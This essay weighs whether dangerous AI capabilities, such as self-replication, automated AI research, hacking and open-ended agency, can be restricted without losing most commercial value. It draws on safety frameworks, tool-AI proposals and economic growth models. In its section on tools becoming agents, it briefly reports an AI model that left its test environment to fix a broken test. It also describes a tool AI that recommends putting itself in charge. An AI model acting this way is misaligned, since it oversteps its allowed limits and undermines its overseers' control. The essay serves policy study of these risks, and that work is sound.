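# Whether the most dangerous AI capabilities can be restricted without losing most of AI's commercial value

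## What would be restricted, and what counts as a loss

Selective restriction of AI is the idea that governments or companies could limit a short list of dangerous capabilities and leave the rest of the industry free to grow. A capability is dangerous if it could contribute to very large harm, whoever directs the system. The lists vary, but they usually include an AI system's ability to copy itself, do research that produces better AI, help with hacking or weapons, take open-ended action on its own initiative, and manipulate large numbers of people.

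The idea of restricting only the most dangerous capabilities is partly a reaction to broader plans for a single international project to take over all AI development above a certain size. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, objects that such a project would stop the most helpful AI along with the most dangerous. Its author, who describes the note as work in progress, prefers a "more surgical" approach. Supporters hold that the danger lies in a few skills that developers can separate from the rest, and that companies could still make large profits without them. Critics hold that generality (the breadth of tasks one system can do) and autonomy (how far a system chooses and carries out its own steps without human approval) produce both the danger and the profit, so developers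 cannot remove the danger and keep the profit.

### Five capabilities

Autonomous replication means an AI system copying itself to new computers and keeping itself running without human help. People fear it because no single company or government could then switch the system off. Google's May 2024 safety framework describes a model that acquires resources on its own and uses them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself" (quoted in *Unmitigated?*, a 2026 study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks). These resources would be things like money, accounts and rented servers.

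Automated AI research is AI designing, training and improving AI systems. Forethought ranks this as the most worrying capability because once AI can do the whole job, progress probably becomes so fast that people have little time to respond to anything else that goes wrong, and a company or country with a small lead could turn it into a decisive one. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI improves its successors, which then improve theirs, with little or no human involvement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that this might raise the risk of humans losing control over AI systems.

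The fear with hacking and weapons-relevant skills is that many more people could carry out attacks that once took experts. Amazon's safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes at length, gives unusually concrete thresholds. A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its expert-level, interactive instruction would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. It crosses the hacking threshold if it would let someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of the field find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. Both thresholds count only help that goes beyond other publicly available research and tools, so a model that explains what any textbook explains does not cross them. Much of what paying customers want from a model in biology or computer security is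 in the textbooks, and a limit set at these thresholds would still allow it.

Open-ended agency is the ability to pursue a broad goal over a long stretch of work, choosing the steps along the way without a fixed limit on what they may be. If the goal is wrong, or the system has misunderstood it, nobody can stop the damage early. Anthropic warned investors about this when it filed to go public, saying that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Proposals for "tool AI", which is AI deliberately designed without high autonomy, generality or intelligence, are aimed largely at this capability.

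Manipulation at scale means changing what large numbers of people believe or do by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. An AI system can tailor the messages to each person. The fear is that whoever controls such a system could influence an election or a public panic very cheaply. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report that tests leading models for severe risks, found current reasoning models significantly better at persuasion than earlier generations.

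That report tests hacking, biology and chemistry, persuasion, AI research and self-replication separately, as most safety frameworks do. This is a sensible way to run tests, but it can make the capabilities seem like the same sort of thing. A filter can at least try to recognise weapons-relevant biology, because it is a topic. Open-ended agency is a way of working that a system can apply to any topic, including payroll and pathogens. Self-replication and AI research fall somewhere between, because each is a recognisable job made up of ordinary skills such as writing code and administering servers.

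### Where to put a limit

A developer can restrict a skill as early as training, by leaving out the data or exercises that would teach it to the model. This is the only technical limit that still holds after someone steals the model or the developer publishes its trained parameters as an open-weight model, though it may not hold for long. Forethought lists as a risk of its own proposal that third parties could add the prohibited skill to a permitted model by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further.

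If the model does learn the skill, customers can still be kept from using it. The developer can keep the whole model inside the company or, more selectively, screen its use with a safety classifier, a separate AI system that detects and blocks restricted requests or answers. Instead of a refusal, the customer may get a fallback, an answer from a weaker model.

Trusted access is less strict, since the developer serves the capability to users it has vetted, such as hospital laboratories or security firms. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the main test so far of withholding skills from the public while letting a smaller group use them. Alternatively, the developer can serve everyone but limit what the system may do. For instance, the system might have to ask before spending money, stop after a set number of hours, or work without an internet connection.

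The last option is law, which can require any of the above or forbid the capability outright. Forethought sketches two legal forms. Both apply only to the largest training runs, those above a threshold number of floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs in training a model). Under the first, a company needs permission for any such run, and gets it if the company is trusted, accepts oversight and agrees not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. The second requires no permission but makes it illegal to build a system above the threshold that meaningfully improves that automation. Forethought calls the first more restrictive and the second riskier.

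Either law would have to define what it forbids, and a reader who commented on the note doubted that anyone could draw a clear line around AI research. Forethought's reply is, in effect, a comparison to financial fraud, which is illegal even though no statute lists every way to commit it. So few companies could afford training runs of this size that inspectors could audit a model's capabilities at intervals during training, or even work inside the company. The comparison to fraud seems fair for enforcement. It is less reassuring about lost business, because a company facing severe penalties and a vague boundary will probably give up some permitted business to avoid crossing it.

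The stage at which a capability is restricted also determines who loses it. A limit in training, or a legal ban on building the system, takes the capability away from everyone, including the developer. If the developer instead withholds it from some or all customers, those customers go without it but the developer still has it. Withholding it does not restrict other developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, records one comment that containment becomes infeasible once such capabilities have spread.

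### Commercial, social and strategic value

Commercial value is what customers pay for AI or gain from using it. The payments are easier to measure. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest sellers of AI models, at $100 billion by July 2026. Annualized revenue projects recent sales over a full year. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put the figure at $105 billion by August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, and cited estimates of $175 billion to $200 billion for the whole generative AI market.

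These totals are less exact than they look because the two companies count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion in October, or $70 billion by Anthropic's method. Anthropic's own figure for the end of that month was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The sum is therefore roughly $130 billion to $150 billion, depending on which method is used for OpenAI. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in revenue over the first nine months of the year, so much of its annualized figure is recent growth projected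 forward.

Much of the revenue seems to come from software work. You and Bye suggest that the jump in 2026 may have happened because coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, crossed a threshold of usefulness late in 2025. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business users of Claude who do not write code spend less than $75 a month on average. Neither point establishes the share of revenue that depends on autonomy, but both suggest that it is large.

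Wider social benefit goes to people who neither buy nor sell the AI. Forethought's examples include cancer screening, forecasting and policy advice, and it wants governments to encourage the most useful of these with subsidies, prizes and advance purchase commitments. Such measures make sense only if ordinary sales reward the work too little. A limit on AI's biological capabilities could therefore delay a vaccine even if it barely reduced revenue.

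Strategic value is the advantage a capability gives a company or a state over its rivals, even if nobody ever sells it. Automated AI research is the clearest case, since a laboratory earns no direct revenue from using its own model to build the next one. In a critical reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company's core plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). His phrasing is harsher than a company would choose. Rivalry also explains why companies rarely volunteer for such limits. Fortune (2026) quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models while its competitors pressed ahead. A ban on automated AI research could therefore reduce current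 sales only slightly and still meet fierce resistance.

### Working out the loss

For commercial value, a rough account of the loss needs three numbers for each kind of use: its share of total value, the share of it that the limit blocks, and the share of the blocked value that a substitute preserves. The substitute might be a weaker model, a human expert, or the same system working more slowly under supervision. The loss is then

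share of value lost = sum over kinds of use of (share of value) × (share blocked) × (1 − share the substitute preserves)

The table works this out with invented numbers. They are there to show how the sum behaves and are not estimates.

| Kind of use | Share of value | Share blocked | Substitute preserves | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4% | 90% | 60% | 1.4% |
| Security work | 5% | 50% | 50% | 1.3% |
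| Agent work | 60% | 100% (all of it slowed) | 50% | 30% |
| Everything else | 31% | 0% | n/a | 0% |

On revenue of $100 billion a year, the biology limit would cost about $1.4 billion and the limit on agents $30 billion. Biology is the more heavily blocked of the two topics, but limiting it still costs very little because a limit on a topic can never cost more than the topic is worth. Even a total ban on biology with no substitute would lose 4% of revenue. A limit on a general property such as autonomy can cost as much as everything that relies on that property is worth. The agent limit would cost as little as the biology limit only if the slowed agents kept nearly 98% of their value. The loss therefore depends on how good the substitute is, which people debating whether to "ban agents" can easily overlook.

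Restricting a topic loses little revenue only if the restriction stays within that topic, and even a filter that looks very accurate can do most of its commercial damage elsewhere. Suppose the biology filter also blocks 2% of all other business by mistake, and those customers get no substitute. These false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks) lose another 1.9% of total business, which is more than the intended restriction loses.

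The formula leaves out at least three things, one of which is future uses. It treats today's shares as fixed, although the business grew 3.5-fold in about eight months. One possible next step, mentioned by You and Bye, is automating office work well beyond coding. A limit that costs 2% now might rule out a use that would have been a fifth of the market in 2029.

Customers can also move to rivals. After the US government issued an order against Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that foreign customers might drift toward homegrown alternatives. A customer who leaves over one blocked use may take all its other business too, and about 250 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $10 million over the previous year. The restricted company would then lose more than the formula predicts, but the industry as a whole may lose less because the money goes to rivals. In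 that case, a rival may well be selling the dangerous capability.

The third omission is the harm that a limit prevents, which is the reason for having one. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident might cause more damage than any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, could cover. Losing 30% of the AI industry's revenue could be reasonable if the limit made a loss that large much less likely.

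## Whether danger and value come from the same properties

A 30% loss may be worth accepting, but avoiding it would be better. People who think developers can avoid most of the loss usually argue that the danger requires a combination of properties, while most of what customers and society want requires only some of them. Their opponents think the properties are hard to separate and that market pressure will keep leading developers to recombine them.

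### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, gives the simplest version of the case for separating danger from value. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by its autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the best human experts. Aguirre thinks this combination makes people so effective, and that a machine with it could replace people outright. He also thinks nobody could control such a machine, because nobody could understand or predict it.

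Systems with only one of the properties already exist, and they worry him least. A bot that bids in auctions acts on its own, but it is not very clever and does nothing else. A small language model will discuss anything, but not very well, and it takes no action. DeepMind's program AlphaGo is better at Go than any human but useless for anything else. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier. His example is a passive "oracle", which is clever and general but only answers questions. A self-driving car would be another, since it is autonomous and capable within one domain.

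Aguirre would allow all of these as "tool AI" if people make the important decisions or the developer can guarantee limits on what the system does. The guarantee would have to include a numerical probability of failure and a justification for that number, as engineers must supply for other safety-critical machines. He would cap the computing power used for AI and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties. Developers of more limited systems would get legal protection from that liability, which would give companies a commercial reason to build them.

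The most important claim for commercial value is that tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". Aguirre makes it in *Engineering the future*, the Keep The Future Human web version of his chapter on what to build instead. He argues that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and that many of the best systems for speech, images and scientific prediction are narrow. He also expects human scientists with powerful tools to do most of what an artificial scientist would. Cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost".

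The three properties come in degrees, and products have moved a long way towards the dangerous combination since March 2025, when Aguirre wrote that most released systems could not carry out complex plans accurately. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5, which it said could work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude model. The payments company Stripe reported that in one day it made a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months. A limit on the combination once seemed to affect only hypothetical machines, but it would now come close to restricting products that companies sell.

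### Services instead of a single agent

Aguirre is clearer about which systems to avoid than about how the permitted ones would do a general agent's work. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) had already proposed a way, called comprehensive AI services. A customer asks for something, such as a translation or a spacecraft design, and automated development tools build, test and assemble components for that task. If no suitable component exists, another service develops one. Together, the services could eventually do anything a general agent could, although none of them would need broad goals of its own.

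Drexler uses biomedical research as an example. A single agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. In his alternative, separate systems model cells, run experiments, compare research proposals and manage projects, while people oversee funding, tests on living subjects and clinical use. Law and institutional rules already require much of this oversight, so he counts it as part of the job. Developers could also limit each system by controlling what information it receives, how large it is and whether it keeps what it learns.

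In theory, this gives up very little. Drexler allows agents, even highly capable ones, if their tasks have limits. He also expects AI to take over fast "tactical" decisions, such as in financial trading and missile defence. People would keep the strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed, because a system that can make an excellent decision can just as well suggest several excellent options. The plan would exclude only self-modifying agents with open-ended goals, and he sees "no compelling, practical motivation" for building one.

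Drexler concedes that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. The same services could build a dangerous agent, and he thinks somebody probably will build one unless others prevent it. His scheme offers a way to get most of the value without open-ended agency, but only by relying more heavily on automated AI research, another of the five dangerous capabilities and the one Forethought ranks as most worrying. A ban on improving that automation would therefore forbid what the scheme depends on. His later restatement, AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, keeps the central claim that people can steer extremely capable AI through structured workflows, without agents that have their own agendas.

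### An AI that only answers questions

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues would remove agency more thoroughly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and intelligence. It argues that a system needs all three before people could lose control of it in the ways it warns about. The paper's proposed "Scientist AI", an oracle in Aguirre's terms, has no goals and almost no affordances, but it keeps its intelligence and can apply it to any subject.

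It has two parts. The first, a world model, generates theories of cause and effect that might explain the data, and weights each one:

weight of a theory is proportional to (probability of the data if the theory is true) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

The second factor favours short theories. The designers hope it will also keep out hidden agendas, since a theory with an agenda written into it would be longer, and ten extra bits cut its weight by a factor of 1,024. The second part, an inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates how likely the answer is:

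probability of the answer = sum over theories of (weight of the theory) × (probability of the answer if the theory is true)

Here the weights add up to 1. In an invented example, two theories fit what is known about a drug. One has a weight of 0.7 and implies a 1% chance of serious harm, and the other has a weight of 0.3 and implies a 40% chance. The machine outputs 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or 12.7%. A system that adopted the more likely theory would output 1%, which might lead someone to approve the drug.

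The system keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it has nowhere to store a long-term plan. It could still do a lot of science. It could pick the experiment whose result would best distinguish between competing theories, and people could run it and add the result to the system's data. It could also serve as a guardrail for other AI by estimating the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

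A Scientist AI would not do the work itself. A company that wants its software rewritten would get well-calibrated judgements about rewriting software, but would still have to find someone to write it. If the company used an AI agent with a Scientist AI as a guardrail, it would get most of the value back, but it would be using an agent again. The paper by Bengio and colleagues also leaves open how to scale up the underlying methods, which researchers had by then tried only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than leading models.

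Even if Scientist AI succeeded completely, it would mainly address loss of control. The paper acknowledges that a malicious user could ask a Scientist AI to help design a biological weapon, and proposes having a second copy of the system screen questions and answers for danger, backed by law and regulation. So an AI without goals can still need the same sort of filter as an ordinary chatbot.

### Why tools tend to become agents

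All three proposals would have to survive competition from systems without the same limits. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that draws mostly on machine-learning research from the 2010s, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that they would lose. Branwen disputes Holden Karnofsky's idea that future AI could work like Google Maps. In Karnofsky's terms, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool shows its result to a person, while the agent carries the action out.

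Branwen's economic argument comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much the slowest step limits a process. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, improving the other steps can make it at most 1/h times faster. For example, if human review causes half of a trading system's delay, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. The incentive to remove the person grows as AI improves. If the AI takes 50 minutes to do a job and a person takes ten minutes to check it, dropping the check makes the job 1.2 times faster. Once the AI needs only five minutes, dropping the check makes the job three times faster.

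The human check may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, Branwen writes, players were increasingly winning because their human opponents had made mistakes, some as trivial as misclicks. Customers also prefer agents because they want the result, not advice on how to get it. Someone who opens Google Maps, for example, wants to be at the destination. Branwen accepts that law and the fear of disasters can slow the shift to agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to be permanent.

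The second half of the essay argues that agents will also be more intelligent. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, in which case it is a tool. The best agent should therefore do at least as well as the best tool on any problem, provided it has enough data to learn when acting helps. Often it should do better, because learning is full of choices:

- While working on an answer, a network can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing.
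- During training, it can choose which examples to study, or ask for new ones.
- Before training, an AI system can choose the design of the next network, such as its layers and learning rate.
- In an environment, it can try things and see what happens. AlphaGo started by predicting human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game had reached.

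A system can need much less data if it chooses that data itself. Suppose it has to find the temperature at which a material cracks, to within one degree, in a range of 100 degrees. It would need about 100 tests at random temperatures, but only seven if it always tests the middle of the remaining range. The advantage grows with the precision required, because for an error of ε, random testing takes on the order of 1/ε tests, while repeatedly halving the range takes on the order of log(1/ε).

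This argument is convincing about learning, but it uses the word "agent" very broadly. A network that decides which part of a photograph to examine cannot spend money or copy itself. AlphaGo learned by acting, but its only actions were moves on a board, which is why Aguirre can list it among his least problematic systems. Scientist AI would also choose its own experiments, but people would run them. Developers can apparently get much of the benefit of letting a system make choices without letting it act freely in the world.

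Branwen's best reply is that there is no natural point at which to stop giving an algorithm more control. Branwen argues that no firm boundary separates an algorithm from its environment, and that an algorithm can do more with each additional layer it controls. For drug discovery or running a business, the outermost layer is the real world. If people have to carry out each experiment, they bring back the delay described in the economic argument.

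Neither half of the essay establishes how large the advantage of agents over tools is. "At least as good" is true whether agents are 1% better or a hundred times better, and the commercial loss from a limit depends on the size of the advantage. The economic half gives a way to estimate it case by case, and the estimate varies enormously with where in the process a person must give approval. Spending an hour approving the plan for a 24-hour job adds about 4% to the time. Spending a minute approving each of 1,000 steps adds nearly 17 hours. Drexler's division between strategic and tactical decisions is in effect a proposal to keep the first kind of approval and drop the second.

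### A loop and some software

Turning a tool into an agent takes very little work and no change to the model. A short program gives the model a goal, asks for the next step, carries it out through a web browser or command line, adds the result to the model's input and asks again. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could do this to a Scientist AI, even inadvertently, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and acting on the answers. The loop would supply the memory and the means of acting that the designers had left out.

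*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, adds that a tool AI might recommend its own conversion into an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan that uses the available resources, the AI is itself one of those resources, so the best plan may well be to put it in charge. This argument seems right for a tool that searches all possible plans. It is weaker if the developer rules out plans that put the AI in charge, or has a second system check for them.

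Developers are also turning their own tools into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superintelligence, argues that AI companies pursue agents because their users want them, and that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. A single incident cannot establish a tendency, but the claim about user demand is hard to dispute now that coding agents appear to bring in so much of the revenue.

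A rule that permits only tools would therefore have to cover both the model and what customers connect to it. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can at least look for such loops and cut them off, but it loses that ability once it publishes the parameters.

### Dangerous skill as a by-product

Evidence from 2026 suggests that a developer may not be able to remove hacking or weapons-relevant biology just by declining to teach them, although as topics they look easier to remove than agency. In April, Anthropic released a preview of its Mythos model to only a small group of companies, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous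 behaviour.

Other descriptions of the model fit this account. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the head of Anthropic's frontier red team, which looks for dangerous abilities in its models, attributed the hacking skill to the model's autonomy and sophisticated reasoning. Anthropic also reported a "striking leap" over its previous best model on many tests, so hacking improved along with much else. This makes sense because finding a security flaw, like debugging, requires noticing where a program does something its author did not intend. Exploiting the flaw requires persisting through many failed attempts, as does any long piece of engineering.

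This is strong evidence that leaving out security training does not stop a model from learning to hack, but weaker evidence that models that code well will always hack well, because Anthropic was describing only one model. To settle the question, someone would have to train similar models on different mixtures of code, reasoning and autonomous tasks, and see whether any of them codes nearly as well but hacks much worse.

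The biological example is a more precise case of an ability that could help someone design either a better therapy or a dangerous virus. Anthropic tested several models on adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to carry gene therapies into cells. Each model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The viruses were unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics, so the models could not have read the results beforehand. Although Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for this task, the Mythos-class models used biological reasoning alone to beat protein language models, which are specialised systems trained on proteins.

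Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so success at it is still far from designing a pathogen. But the comparison weakens two arguments that danger and value can be separated. If general training produces weapons-relevant biology skills, a developer cannot keep them out just by not training for them, and would need a more drastic step, such as filtering biology out of the training data. And if a general model can beat the specialist, narrow tools may be a poorer substitute than Aguirre expects.

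Narrow tools are still useful, however. In a separate test, Anthropic had Mythos 5 design proteins using specialised software and no human help. It matched or beat skilled human operators, and nine of its 14 targets yielded strong candidates for drug design. Drexler could fairly point out that the specialised software did part of the work, while Branwen could reply that the model did what is normally a scientist's job by choosing the binding sites, selecting and running the tools, and recovering from failures.

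### Shared origins and separate uses

Even if a model's hacking skill comes from learning to code, filters can restrict hacking while leaving most profitable uses available. Fable 5, the public version, and Mythos 5, the restricted one, are the same underlying model with different filters. In early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions never set off a filter, and in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos.

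The number of sessions blocked doesn't measure lost revenue, because a biology company's most valuable requests may be the ones blocked. The filters also protect only against misuse by customers. They do little if the model itself starts to pursue the wrong goal, because it still has the dangerous skill. The shared origin of danger and value is therefore a much bigger obstacle to limiting what a model learns in training than to limiting what is sold, and it matters more for loss of control than for misuse.

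Critics of selective limits have a stronger argument against restricting autonomy than against restricting topics. A filter can block hacking in Fable with little effect on most customers, who never ask for it. But many customers pay for long autonomous work, which no filter can remove without damaging the product. Supporters can answer that long work need not be open-ended. Stripe's job was enormous, but it had a defined end and a limited setting, unlike an instruction to make as much money as possible. If most paying work is like Stripe's, a ban on open-ended goals might sacrifice little commercial value, while a ban on autonomy would sacrifice a great deal. Such a ban on open-ended goals would not help with hacking, since breaking into a particular company also has a defined end.

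Aguirre offers no measurement to support his claim of "almost everything", and his own account of the industry gives a reason to doubt it. He writes that companies race towards AGI to capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion in annual output by automating away labour costs. If that is what they are after, a rule that keeps AI from replacing people would remove much of it. His claim could then be true of social benefit but false of commercial value, since humanity could get nearly everything it wants while investors get far less than they hoped for.

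His best reply is that waiting is reversible. If tools disappoint, people can build AGI later, when they know how to control it, whereas a disaster with AGI may leave no second chance. That is a good reason to accept a loss, but not evidence that the loss would be small. His opponents have not measured the gap either. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion at present value, but it does not separate the value of agents from the value of a very good oracle. Nobody can measure the value of future systems, but records of how much work customers already hand over to AI can narrow the range of estimates for present ones.

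## How much of AI's economic value needs full automation

Economists who study AI usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A nurse writes notes, gives injections, calms patients and notices when something is wrong, and a machine may be able to take over the notes long before it can do the rest. AI can automate a task, doing it from start to finish with little human involvement, or augment it, helping a person who stays involved and decides. Many proposals to limit open-ended agency would in effect require a person to stay in charge. They would still allow augmentation, so their economic cost depends on how much of AI's value comes from automation.

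A company can automate most of the tasks in a job and still need someone to do the job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones explains that radiologists do more than read scans, and that automating three quarters of a job's tasks can raise the wages of the people who do the rest. If AI automates every task, as it may for Uber drivers, wages fall. Few jobs have reached that point. According to the Anthropic economist Peter McCrory, Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation on the US Labor Department's list (Fortune, July 2026).

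### The price of keeping a person involved

Branwen used Amdahl's law to argue that tools will lose to agents. The same law gives the most that a customer could gain under a rule that keeps people in charge. If a fraction h of the work must stay human, and AI does the rest a times faster, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/a)

The cap of 1/h is five times if 20% of the work stays human, and ten times if 10% does.

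| Speed of AI on its part | Speed-up with 20% human work | Speed-up with 10% human work | Speed-up with no human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 9.2 | 100 |
| No limit | 5 | 10 | No limit |

If AI doubles the speed of work, requiring a person to do a fifth of the work gives up about a sixth of the possible speed. If AI is 100 times faster than a person, the same rule gives up about 95%. A rule that costs customers little today could therefore become very expensive as AI gets faster.

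Measuring the loss by speed can exaggerate it, however. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on wages for payroll work and AI costs almost nothing. Full automation would save $1 million, and a rule that keeps 20% of the work human would still save $800,000. The company needs only a limited amount of payroll work, so the change in savings is a better measure of its loss than the change in speed. In software or drug discovery, where customers might want 100 times as much work if they could get it, the limit that human work puts on speed matters more.

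Better tools for checking work would also reduce the fraction h, as would starting other jobs while the AI is busy, since the person would spend less time waiting. But h grows if a rule brings the person in halfway through. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps and call an unbroken run of AI steps a chain. In a hypothetical ten-step job, a person might check the result once if AI does every step. If a rule reserves the fifth step for a person, someone has to do that step by hand and check two chains. A firm may therefore prefer to give AI a step that a person would do better.

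### Weak links in the whole economy

Amdahl's law describes one job, but economists have a similar idea for the whole economy. They call tasks "weak links" if they substitute poorly for one another. A phone company with excellent designers but no factory has no phones to sell, and hiring better designers will not help. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite even if machines do some tasks infinitely well.

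Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what would happen if AI did exactly that for tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US output. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 1/2, unlimited software would make the economy only 2% larger. If all the cognitive work that a person could do remotely makes up a third of output, automating it would add just under 20% with σ at 0.3 and 50% with σ at 1/2, and would more than triple output with σ at 3/4. The calculation does not move the freed workers into other tasks, so it probably understates the long-run gain. The result also depends heavily on σ, which is hard to know for an economy that AI has reorganised.

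Jones and Tonetti's full model adds a feedback loop in which AI helps people produce ideas, the ideas improve machines, and better machines automate more tasks, including research tasks. Even so, in the January 2026 version of the paper, output per person is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be without any acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. The March version lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.3, among other changes, and its 2060 figure is 13%. Jones's slides from May give 15%. The exact number is unsettled, but in all three versions the gain is small for a technology that might eventually do almost everything.

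For those figures, Jones and Tonetti assume that machines keep improving as they have across American private business since 1950. They also try a case in which all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so by that point the model no longer describes a real economy. The fast case also starts with growth of 4.2% a year in 2020, about twice the historical trend.

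The exception for essential tasks matters here because a rule that keeps people in charge would in effect create such tasks by law. In the slow case, Jones and Tonetti compare an economy that eventually automates everything with one in which machines never take over 3% of tasks. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. In the fast case, the reserved tasks prevent the explosion. The same rule could therefore have almost no effect on output this century or prevent most of an enormous boom, depending on how quickly machines improve.

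Stopping automation where it is could sacrifice far more growth than reserving a few tasks for people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, even though machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did. If the software industry had automated no new tasks after 1987, it would have lost at least 50%. These estimates are shaky because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in which year, and because the 87% falls to 57% if σ is 0.1. Still, they are a good reason to doubt that the economic losses would stay small for long under a rule that listed the tasks AI may do and never extended the list.

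Weak links also affect when benefits and harms arrive. Jones argues that large gains come only after AI automates the vast majority of the links, while an attacker who uses AI to break one link, such as the financial system, can do great damage immediately. In his slides, he roughly calculates what safety is worth. If people value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, which is more than a year's output per person. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of output a year. In the slow case, giving up the whole acceleration would cost only 4% of income by 2040, so it would be worth doing if it removed a 1% risk of death. Jones warns that his calculation ignores how well the spending would work, and the same caveat applies to a restriction.

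### Forecasts with and without people

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between modest and explosive forecasts largely to weak links. Anyone who believes the modest forecasts should expect a rule that requires people to cost little, because employers in those forecasts would need people anyway.

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the best-known modest forecast. According to Jones and Tonetti, Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on each task. The result is low mainly because he assumes that companies will find it profitable to use AI on only about 5% of tasks within ten years. His figure for the savings comes from experiments in which writers and customer-service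 staff worked with AI assistants. Because those people were already in charge, nearly all of the gain he forecasts would remain under a rule that kept people in charge. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year, so even modest forecasts that assume no restrictions can differ sevenfold.

Erik Brynjolfsson's essay *The Turing Trap* (2022) makes the strongest claim for augmentation, though it gives no growth figure. Brynjolfsson thinks machines that help people do new things create more value than machines that imitate people and take over their existing work. He also argues that companies, researchers and the tax system push too hard towards imitation, which leaves workers with less bargaining power. If he is right, a rule that keeps people in charge would preserve most of AI's social value and might increase it. But his argument assumes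 that people will still have something to add. If AI can do the new tasks just as well alone, the person becomes a hindrance, as in the later years of advanced chess.

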